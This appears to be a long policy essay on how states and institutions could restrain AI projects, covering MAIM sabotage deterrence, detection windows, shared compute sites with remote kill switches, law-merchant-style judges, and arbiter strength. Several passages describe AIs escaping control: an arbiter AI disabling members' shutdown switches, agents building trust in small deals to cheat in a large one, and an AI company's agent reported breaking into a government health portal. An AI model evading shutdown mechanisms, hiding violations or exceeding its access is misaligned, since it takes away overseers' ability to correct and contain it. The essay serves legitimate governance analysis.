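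John Mearsheimer, a realist in the tradition of Waltz, criticized collective security in a 1994 article. Under this system, each state must treat an attack on any other as an attack on itself and rely on the others to do the same. Yet the system exists only because some states may be aggressive, and Mearsheimer saw no explanation of how states that fear each other would come to trust each other this much. If a state neglects its own position and nobody comes to help when it is attacked, it is worse off than if it had never joined.

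Mearsheimer counted nine demanding requirements for collective security. Among other things, states would have to respond quickly, share the costs fairly, and be willing to turn every local war into a general one. He also pointed out that even the theory's supporters doubted it. Claude, who was sympathetic to it, thought "unrealistic" was a fair description.

The Kupchans replied in 1995 that this criticism applied to the most ambitious version of collective security. They also count a concert, which demands much less, as a form of collective security. They denied that a failure would leave members worse off. If some members break their promises, those that feel directly threatened will still fight, as they would in an ordinary balance of power. So the coalition should be at least as large as it would be without the system, and regular meetings might help states notice an aggressor sooner.

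This reply is convincing as long as members keep up their own defences, because a company that does so loses little if the others let it down. A company that has cut its security budget, or shown its rivals exactly how its security works, could lose a great deal.

Wendt (1995) adds that collective security doesn't belong to any single theory of institutions, since one can defend it by arguing either that it serves the interests states already have or that states can come to want different things. The second argument might apply more literally to AIs, because developers can try to train a system to value keeping the peace. But a developer that fears its rivals also has a reason to train an AI that puts its owner first, and outsiders would find it hard to check which kind of AI it had trained.

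### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system that needs much less trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

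A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, or destroy them if it lost control, so rivals have a reason to act in either case. They would start with spying. If that wasn't enough, they could secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed poorly, then openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and then with missiles. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

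The threat works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to, because burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that hackers and insiders could still damage a buried one. They would also like states to agree not to fortify their projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

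MAIM resembles a balance of power rather than collective security, since nobody promises to defend anyone else. But it doesn't depend on comparing members' total power. Even if the United States has more computing power than everyone else combined, as Segal's figures imply, China might still be able to cut off the electricity to an American data centre. MAIM can therefore restrain a member that would otherwise be too strong to punish, but only until that member has a finished superintelligence to defend it.

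The members also don't have to agree on who the aggressor is, because each state judges for itself. This saves time, but a state can attack a harmless project by mistake, or attack a commercial rival and call it self-defence. No state has to fight a friend, as long as every dangerous project has at least one capable enemy.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state whose project is sabotaged loses much the same thing as a state that gives its project up, which weakens the incentive to stop. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of ruining the attempt. Carrying on is then worth 20 on average, minus the cost of the project. The state should carry on if that cost is 10 and stop if it is 30. The threat of sabotage therefore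 deters a state only if trying and failing is considerably worse than not trying.

Sabotage might also only slow a project down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that developers track their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage destroys a quarter of each month's progress, a project that needed 24 months will need 32. And if sabotage slows both sides equally, neither gains on the other. This is roughly what happened in the war games MIRI describes, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going.

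MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important players already believe in it. One leader who hasn't heard the warning, or thinks it is a bluff, could start the project that triggers the attack. The paper also warns that states would want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police the other. Training AIs this way might make them more inclined to seek power, though states might well do it anyway.

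*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered many of the critics and clarified what MAIM has to achieve. MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation, so it doesn't matter if the victim never learns who attacked. It only has to delay superintelligence for some years, until states have better means of verification. Even a state determined to carry on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. In the example, the threat could raise the cost of trying from 10 to 30.

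Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race. States would fear a rival's superintelligence, and think about attacking it, even if nobody had named the policy. This seems right, but it supports MAIM only as a description of what states would do. It doesn't settle whether announcing the threat increases or reduces the danger.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have looked for less aggressive alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller set out a strategy to make the American AI industry so resilient that attacking it would hardly be worthwhile. This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which relies on projects being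 easy to attack. A resilient industry is a less tempting target in a crisis, but it is also harder for anyone to stop if it is building something dangerous.

### Seeing a violation in time

All of these threats depend on someone noticing the violation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear line, a nuclear attack, and everyone knows when a rival has crossed it. Automated research is more gradual. If AIs do 60 per cent of a company's research this year, 80 per cent next year and 95 per cent the year after, there may never be a day when a rival can say the company has broken the rule.

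MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and that they can make a model much more capable after its main training is over. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, raises the same objection. Cotra points out that companies may also keep their best systems to themselves, which would make the agency's job harder.

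Sabotage or punishment can stop a bid for supremacy only if

detection time + decision time + time to disable the project < time to a decisive lead

Suppose rivals need one month to notice the project, one to agree on what to do, and one to disable it. They could stop a project that would take six months to give its owner a decisive lead, but not one that would take six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which should leave enough time. MIRI thinks recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify and stop. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so both estimates are guesses.

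Inspections would shorten the detection time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them, and suggest that AI inspectors could check a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, so it would need inspections before it could make the threat. States do have some leverage without inspections, since spies can see something and a state can threaten to punish secrecy itself. But a state that punishes secrecy will sometimes attack a rival that was only protecting its trade secrets.

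MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and power lines are easier to see than research, and stopping a project years before it becomes dangerous leaves plenty of time to argue about the evidence. But the world would also give up some harmless and useful AI.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often practically identical and an inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Like the Concert of Europe,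 the cartel would be a selective club, and companies might join to avoid losing access to important markets. It would do less about a civilian project heading for superintelligence, because that project could comply with all the labelling rules.

### An international body that its members could stop

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 extension of MAIM, would make violations easier to see by putting most of the world's most advanced computing power at one site or very few sites. An international body would run these sites, develop AI there and track the supply of new chips. States would use the resulting AIs for approved purposes, and the body would monitor what the AIs did. If a state broke the rules, the body could cut off its access, first to the best models and eventually to computing power in general.

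Such a body would monitor, judge and enforce, so it would be a full arbiter. To keep it from becoming a singleton, the strategy leaves its members ways to stop it. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down computing sites remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that if a hostile group took control of the body, a state with suitable missiles could still destroy a site without killing many people.

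The low voting threshold deals with two of the conditions that defeated the League. The members no longer need general agreement on who the aggressor is, and they can act even if up to 70 per cent of them are the violator's friends. Suppose a real violation occurs and each of ten members has an independent, even chance of voting to act. The probability of action is about 95 per cent if three votes are enough, but 38 per cent if the rules require six.

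But a low threshold also makes abuse easier. Suppose there is no violation, and each member has a 10 per cent chance in any year of voting for a shutdown by mistake or for its own advantage. With a threshold of three, the probability of a needless shutdown is 7 per cent a year, or slightly more than half over a decade. With a threshold of six, it is about one in 7,000 a year. The strategy allows for a higher threshold, possibly more than half the members, but every increase makes it easier for a violator's allies to protect it.

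Remote switches would avoid the need to assemble an army, so the members would have enough force as long as the switches worked. It is harder to say how much force the body itself would need if some members sided with a violator, or whether hardware that requires several parties' approval would keep those parties in control. The body would have the best AI in the world and might find a way to disable the switches. The strategy restricts what the body may do with its AI, but this protects the members only to the extent that they can detect a breach.

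Detection would be easier inside the system than under MAIM. The inspectors would already be in the building, the voting rule would speed up the decision, and the switches would speed up the action, so the response might take days instead of months. Secret projects might still exist outside the system. The strategy cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed about 40,000 people and turned out to be around ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated. Dangerous AI might need far fewer people, and it will need fewer chips as methods improve. Under the strategy, the limit on computing power for projects outside the shared sites would fall in response, so the body would have to supervise more and more of the world's computers.

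States that have months to respond can hold a conference, as the Concert of Europe did. If they have only days, they must agree on the rules, install the inspectors and build the switches beforehand, which amounts to creating most of an arbiter. So if AI progress is fast enough, the members may not be able to enforce the rules without a central body, although they might still control that body.

Setting up the shared system would also be dangerous. Under the strategy, France, Britain and other European states would warn the leading AI powers that developing very advanced AI outside that system would threaten everyone's survival. They would back the warning with trade restrictions, then sabotage, and in the extreme case missile strikes on data centres. This would require a strong willingness to fight a friend, since one of the targets could be the United States. According to the proposal,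 early warnings would make such attacks less likely, but it is uncertain whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments are discussing something much milder. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact".

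The government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public good, and bad actors should not be able to get it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

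These guardrails deal mainly with monitoring. The announcement doesn't specify who would decide that a country had broken the Compact, or what the others would do about it. Britain has offered other countries the help of its institute, which could become the start of a shared inspectorate. So far, though, the institute belongs to one member and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

Burnham has been pitching Britain as an honest broker since at least September, when Stanciuc reported the plan in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). The role suits Britain because it has a respected testing institute and isn't one of the two leading AI powers. But because it isn't a leading power, it can't supply most of the force itself, as the United States did in Korea and Kuwait. Britain also plans to seek the international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI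 law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now it would be asking others to accept safeguards it hasn't yet written into such a law.

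## Whether a judge can work without force of its own

Collective enforcement often fails when the members have to decide who broke the rules. The League of Nations took 17 months to agree that Japan was the aggressor in Manchuria. A separate judge could decide faster and leave punishment to the members. Such a judge would need no army, so the premise that an arbiter must be stronger than any group of members wouldn't apply to it. Medieval merchants are the usual example of a group with judges like this.

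### The law merchant

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. They often brought only samples and promised to deliver the goods later. A buyer who received bad cloth might never see the seller again, and no state could enforce payment across Europe. Merchants took such disputes to judges who applied the law merchant, the merchants' own commercial code. The judges had little power over a trader who had gone home. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a game-theoretic model to explain why anyone obeyed them.

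Two traders meet, and each either deals honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each gains 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If they meet only once, both will cheat. Traders who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest, and so can strangers, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because a cheat's next partner can punish the cheating. Milgrom and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which everybody always cheats because no two traders ever meet twice and nobody hears about anyone else's deals.

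Adding a judge gives each round six steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. The victim of a cheat can complain, at a cost of C, but only after paying for the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages, J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses to pay. Nobody can force payment.
6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any unpaid judgment.

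Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. Checking a partner's record mostly benefits other people, by making it harder for cheats to find partners, so a selfish trader would rather save the fee. The condition in step 3 gives each trader a selfish reason to check, because only those who have checked can complain.

### When honesty pays

This behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by being the only one to depart from it, if and only if

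(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next deal matters compared with today's. The function f gives the full cost to the payer of handing over a sum, including anything lost in the transfer. The left side is the value of all the trader's future honest business. The right side contains the extra gain from cheating once and the smallest payment that makes complaining worthwhile for the victim. The damages therefore have to be large enough to cancel the gain and get the victim to complain, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than stop trading.

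In one of the paper's numerical examples, a trader earns 7 by cheating and 1 by dealing honestly, so cheating brings an extra 6. An enquiry costs a third of the profit on an honest deal, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, future business is also worth 6, so a cheat is just willing to pay damages of 6. The victim receives 3, which exactly covers the cost of the complaint. The system can therefore keep traders honest even when cheating is very profitable, but if δ falls to 0.8, future business is worth only 2.7 and traders no longer stay honest.

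AIs could exchange records of each other's conduct with very little effort, but that would remove only part of the need for a judge. Outsiders also have to know whether the accused cheated or the accuser is lying, and a faster network spreads false accusations as quickly as true ones.

### A judge who asks for bribes

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They assume the trader cannot warn anyone else. The threat can still fail, because each trader expects that paying once would invite the same demand before every later deal. The trader is then better off refusing and missing one deal. The judge loses the fee for that deal and gains nothing, so making the threat is unprofitable.

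This works if

α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the most a trader could make by paying a tiny bribe and then cheating the partner, since a trader who expects endless extortion has no future business to protect. In the example above, the left side is about 6.7 and the right side is 6, so the condition narrowly fails. A discount factor of 0.9 is enough to keep traders honest under an honest judge, but protecting them from extortion this way requires about 0.91.

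It seems harder to stop a trader who really has cheated from paying the judge to hide it. Both gain, at the expense of future partners who don't know about the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues don't solve this problem, which is probably the more relevant one for AI, because a company that had secretly trained a much stronger model could offer an inspector a great deal.

### Whether the merchants' judges really lacked force

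The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the Champagne fairs controlled who came in and locked up merchants caught cheating there. Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the model still shows that a judge without force could work in theory, but Champagne is not an example of one.

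Even in the account by Milgrom and colleagues, state enforcement eventually replaced the system. A state could seize a debtor's property or jail the debtor, so traders no longer had to pay to check on their partners before each deal. This saved them more as trade grew. The precedent is slightly worrying because the members of a balance might start with a judge who has no force and later give the judge some, simply because that takes fewer resources.

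### How one verdict brings punishers together

The law merchant gives punishers information about the past, but people who know all the facts may still disagree about what counts as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2010) address this disagreement in *What is Law?*. Their model has no central enforcer, so order depends on individuals punishing together. They define law as a third party's classification of conduct as wrongful or not, and find that it can coordinate punishment only if the classification is unambiguous.

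Suppose an AI company would gain 3 by breaking a safety rule, and each of its five largest customers could cost it 1 by leaving. At least four have to leave to make the violation unprofitable. If each customer decides independently and has a 60 per cent chance of judging the conduct wrong, the probability that four or more leave is about 34 per cent. A customer who expects the others to stay will probably stay too, since being the only one to leave is costly and achieves nothing. If all five follow the same published verdict, each can leave expecting the others to leave too.

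A judge works only if all the parties follow it, but it doesn't have to be wiser than they are. A second judge with a different opinion could therefore do real damage. A judge could also help with the automation of AI research, which is gradual and has no clear red line. The judge could set one, even if its choice of threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

But the customers will act on even a clear verdict only if they care more about the company obeying the rule than about the convenience of keeping their supplier.

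### What strong states do when they lose

The World Trade Organization (WTO) used to have the most developed system of this kind among states. A panel heard each dispute, and either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. A ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The WTO could not itself punish a loser that refused to comply, but it could authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods by a similar amount.

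This sometimes worked against the strongest member. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on imported steel. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, some of them from politically important states such as Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month.

Antigua and Barbuda, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case against the United States, over online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions. WTO rules allow only the winner to retaliate, and Antigua was too small to do much harm. The system therefore lacked the third-party punishment on which both the law merchant and the model of Hadfield and Weingast depend.

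The Appellate Body stopped working because it depended on the members to appoint its judges. Every member had to consent to a new appointment, and the United States, which had complained under several presidents that the judges were exceeding their mandate, refused to agree to any. An appeal needs three judges, and only one remained after two terms ended in December 2019. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

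The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court by withholding consent to new judges, without having to defy its rulings. An AI tribunal could avoid this particular failure, for example by letting judges stay until the members agree on successors, or by appointing them by majority vote. In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up a partial replacement to hear appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined, so the replacement has no authority over the member that disabled the original.

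Courts that rule on territory and the use of force have had mixed results too. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 ruling in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea. But after the International Court awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, Nigeria, the much stronger country, withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008. The United Nations mediated, and several Western governments witnessed the agreement. Nigeria valued its relations with those governments and did not consider the peninsula worth a lasting quarrel.

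A few famous cases suggest that a strong state may obey a court when it wants something from other states that it values more than what the court has told it to give up, but they can't establish how often states comply.

### An actor that can win once and for all

The law merchant also has this limit, because exclusion deters only those who need future dealings. In the numerical example, honesty is the better choice as long as cheating brings an extra gain of no more than 6. If cheating brings supremacy, worth an extra 600, honesty is better only when δ is about 0.999 or higher. Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the cheat loses all future business, whereas an AI that had defeated everyone else could take what it used to buy.

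The judge's influence would probably fade before that point. An AI company today depends on many others for chips, electricity, data centres and customers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest of them. If a tribunal ruled against an AI developer and a few suppliers respected the ruling, the developer would be in serious trouble, even if its models were far ahead and it was stronger overall than any of those suppliers.

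However, a developer with enough chips for two years could ignore a boycott for most of that time, and an AI that could run its own factories and power stations could ignore it permanently. As the leader needs others less, δ effectively falls, and so does the largest temptation the system can withstand.

A judge without force can restrain a much stronger member that still needs the others, so an arbiter does not always have to be stronger than those it restrains. That requirement nearly holds, however, for a member that is about to stop needing the others, which is also the member most likely to become a singleton. A judge without force would have to rule early, while exclusion still hurts that member, but early evidence of a bid for supremacy will usually be ambiguous.

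### Courts and reputations for AI agents

Most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are nowhere near supremacy. They need customers, computing power and permission to act, so they are much more like merchants than great powers. Several recent proposals would give them institutions like those in the law merchant model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single system. It proposes markets, partly sealed off from the outside world, in which agents trade under strict rules. Each agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's legal identity. A fixed identity matters more for AIs than it did for merchants, because a banned agent might start again as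 a fresh copy, whereas a merchant with an unpaid judgment couldn't easily become someone else. The tie to an owner would also cover agents that other agents create.

A tamper-proof log would record what each agent did, and a reputation system would quickly block agents that broke trust. A program could check the result of a simple task and release the payment, while an AI judge would decide whether more complicated work met the contract. Tomašev and colleagues note that such judges would also be open to manipulation and should come from independent bodies.

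*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. It proposes tying an agent's permissions to audits that probe for failures, such as accepting made-up information. An agent could also build a good reputation in a thousand small deals so that it can cheat in a large one. Audits would help with this only if the agent couldn't tell them from real work.

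Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also require an agent to pay a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. This reduces the reliance on future business to deter cheating. For the merchant who gains an extra 6 by cheating and has future business worth only 2.7, a deposit of 3.3 would make up the difference if the judge caught every cheat. If the judge caught half of them, the deposit would have to be about 9.3. An ordinary agent may be able to afford that, but no AI could put down a deposit large enough to offset the gain from ruling the world.

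The deposit also lets whoever holds it punish without anyone's help. Tomašev and colleagues would let overseers freeze an agent's assets, revoke its identity and, in an emergency, halt the whole market. They accept that their framework needs some centralised enforcement, and that powerful humans or the agents themselves might capture it. The overseers would have force inside the market without needing to be stronger than the agents outside it, like the wardens who controlled the gates at Champagne. They would lose that force over an agent that found a way to act outside the market.

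Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because advanced agents would otherwise stay just below each threshold. This is in some tension with Hadfield and Weingast's conclusion that punishers need a clear public rule. Tax authorities deal with this by publishing the law but hiding how they choose whom to audit, and an agent market could probably do the same. It would have to automate much of this work, since agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and, as *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes, humans often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

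### Published rules with and without penalties

A few experiments have tested language models under rules of this sort. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had models run competing firms that could raise their profits by colluding to divide up the market. They ran each of three conditions 90 times across six combinations of models. In the first, the firms faced only ordinary market incentives. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a public list set out offences, penalties and ways to regain good standing, and a program looked for evidence of collusion and applied the penalties.

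Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without rules (45 runs) and 5.6 per cent of those with penalties (5 runs). The written ban alone made no reliable difference, which is good evidence that announcing a rule is not enough, at least for these models in this market. The drop under penalties is not evidence that a judge can work without force, because the program imposed the penalties itself and the firms could not refuse them.

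*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, is closer to the law merchant because the agents had to do the punishing themselves. Models played repeated rounds of a game in which the group does best if everyone contributes to a common pot, but each player does better by keeping its own money. In each round, a model could join a group whose members could spend money to punish or reward one another, or a group without such sanctions. Some models reached and sustained high cooperation. Others cooperated inconsistently, cooperated less over time, or stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated poorly, while some of the more traditional models cooperated well.

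People did better in the experiment that this one adapts. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach reported in 2006 that only about a third of their participants chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end more than 90 per cent were in it and contributing nearly everything they had.

Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar pattern among models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In a game with a common pot, GPT-4o shared its points 96 per cent of the time and o1 only 20 per cent. The reasoning models were also less willing to enforce norms by punishing others at their own expense. If that carried over to stronger systems, a judge who relied on volunteers might find few. However, the law merchant was designed for selfish traders and gives each a private reason to take part, while these experiments mostly tested whether models would punish without one. The models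 are also about two years old, and the stakes were imaginary.

### The White House commitment

The leading AI companies now have an agreement with rules but no outside judge. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promises to put strong internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a committee of its own board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it.

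The most important feature of the law merchant that the AI developers' arrangement lacks is a public record. Görgen (2026) observes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports. A customer, insurer or supplier who wanted to avoid a company with a bad audit would therefore have no official way to learn the result. Nvidia sells chips to many of the other developers and would be well placed to punish a violation, but none of the published commitments provides for this.

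The auditor's incentives also differ from those of the merchants' judge. The judge lived on small fees from all the traders and would lose business by cheating any of them. Each AI company hires its own auditor, who may lose a client by being too strict. Auditors do have reputations to protect. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its failures at the energy company Enron came out. But Enron was bankrupt by then, and a correction that late would help little if the hidden problem were a dangerous AI.

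The accord has become more specific since September. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

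The companies themselves may create something closer to a common judge. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include defining how companies report incidents. OpenAI's record shows why that matters. The company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

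## How strong an arbiter must be, and how it could become a singleton

A judge who relies on boycotts can't restrain an AI that no longer needs the others, so stopping that AI takes force. According to the third premise, an arbiter can enforce rules against the strong only if it outmatches any group of them. Whether it needs that much strength depends on how many AIs break the rules together and how many of the others help the arbiter.

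### How much strength is enough

Suppose the five AIs with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of power add an arbiter of strength R, which always joins the members that keep the rules. The side with the larger total still wins. If the strongest AI breaks the rules alone, the other four outweigh it by 70 to 30 and don't need the arbiter. If the two strongest collude, they have 55 units against 45, so the arbiter has to contribute more than 10. For rule-breakers with S units in total, the condition is

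R > S − (100 − S)

This assumes that every law-abiding member joins the fight. The arbiter needs more strength if they contribute only half of their power, or none of it. The last three columns give the strength it has to exceed.

| Rule-breakers | Their power | All the others help | Half the others' power helps | Nobody helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI | 30 | no arbiter needed | no arbiter needed | 30 |
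| Two strongest | 55 | 10 | 32.5 | 55 |
| Three strongest | 75 | 50 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Four strongest | 90 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| All five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The premise is therefore too strong. An arbiter with 11 units is hardly stronger than the smallest AI, but it can decide a fight between the two strongest and the other three. It is far from being a singleton, because the five together could easily remove it. But the more collusion an arbiter has to withstand, the closer it comes to being a singleton. With more than 100 units, it could defy all five at once, and they could not remove it by force.

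An arbiter can become dangerous well before that, because it can find allies too. With 51 units and the help of the AI that has 25, it could beat the other four by 76 to 75. With 81 units, it could win with any one of the five as an ally, even the smallest. Nearly all the AIs would have to unite to remove an arbiter that strong, and it could offer a small AI a good reward for staying loyal.

People who want an arbiter to protect humans from AIs may be asking for the strongest kind. If AIs hold 98 units, humans hold 2 and all the AIs might collude, the arbiter needs more than 96. If AIs with 40 of those units would side with the humans, it needs only a little more than 16.

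### Surprise, defences and growth

These calculations don't account for who moves first. If a surprise attack could destroy half the arbiter's strength before it reacted, the arbiter would need more than 100 units instead of 50 to withstand the three strongest AIs. An arbiter with inspectors in every data centre might need less, because it could stop a violation before the rule-breakers were ready to fight.

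Strong defences make it easier to protect a victim but harder to punish an offender. Suppose an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to win. If the two strongest AIs attack the other three, their 55 units of strength are not enough to overcome 45, and the victims need no help. But if the two strongest break a rule by secretly training a new model, the arbiter and the other three have to attack them, which takes more than 110 units. The other three supply 45, so the arbiter needs more than 65.

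The same defences protect the arbiter. To remove it by force, the five AIs would have to outweigh it by more than two to one, which their 100 units can't do if it has 50 or more. An arbiter strong enough to disarm the two leading AIs would therefore already be a singleton, unless the members could switch it off or otherwise remove it without a fight.

An arbiter needs more strength as the members grow. In the earlier example, where the leader doubles its power every three months and the others every six, the other four need no help at first. After nine months they need an arbiter with more than 42 units of power, and after twelve months one with more than 200. So an arbiter has to either grow about as fast as the fastest member or limit how fast the members grow. Growing that fast probably means running a leading AI project of its own. Either option would give it much more power than a referee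 has.

### From rival protectors to a single one

Even a weak arbiter might not stay weak. In a close parallel, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether private agencies that sell protection and settle disputes would remain separate if there were no state above them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argued that something very like a state would emerge without anyone intending it. People start by defending themselves and calling on friends for help. But then everyone is always on call, sometimes for a quarrelsome friend who is in the wrong. So they pay specialists, who look into a complaint before acting on it. Eventually a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the two agencies disagree about who is right.

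If two agencies fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, clients move or switch until each agency has a territory to itself. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common judge rather than keep fighting expensive battles. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.

Unlike most goods, protection has a value that depends on what others have bought. Second-best protection is worth little against somebody who has the best. Each client who leaves the weaker agency also weakens it further. Suppose an agency with 45 clients keeps losing to one with 55, and a fifth of its remaining clients switch to the winner each year. It would have 23 clients after three years and about 5 after ten.

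Separate territories seem the least likely of these outcomes among AIs, because an AI can break into a distant computer as easily as a nearby one, although guarding a distant building is harder. The other outcomes are conquest by the strongest agency and a common judge between equals. The common judge is not a singleton in the narrow sense, as long as the agencies keep their own forces and could abolish it together. Nozick's argument therefore leads to a singleton only where one agency keeps winning.

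Nozick also asks what would restrain an agency that turned to robbery. Other agencies might unite against it, or people might boycott its clients, though a boycott fails if the clients can hide whom they pay. An agency that robbed openly would have a harder time than a state, because many citizens think they ought to obey the state and so help it voluntarily. An arbiter made of AI copies and machines would need much less of this help, so it would escape one of the ordinary checks on rulers.

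### Whether settling disputes leads to a cartel

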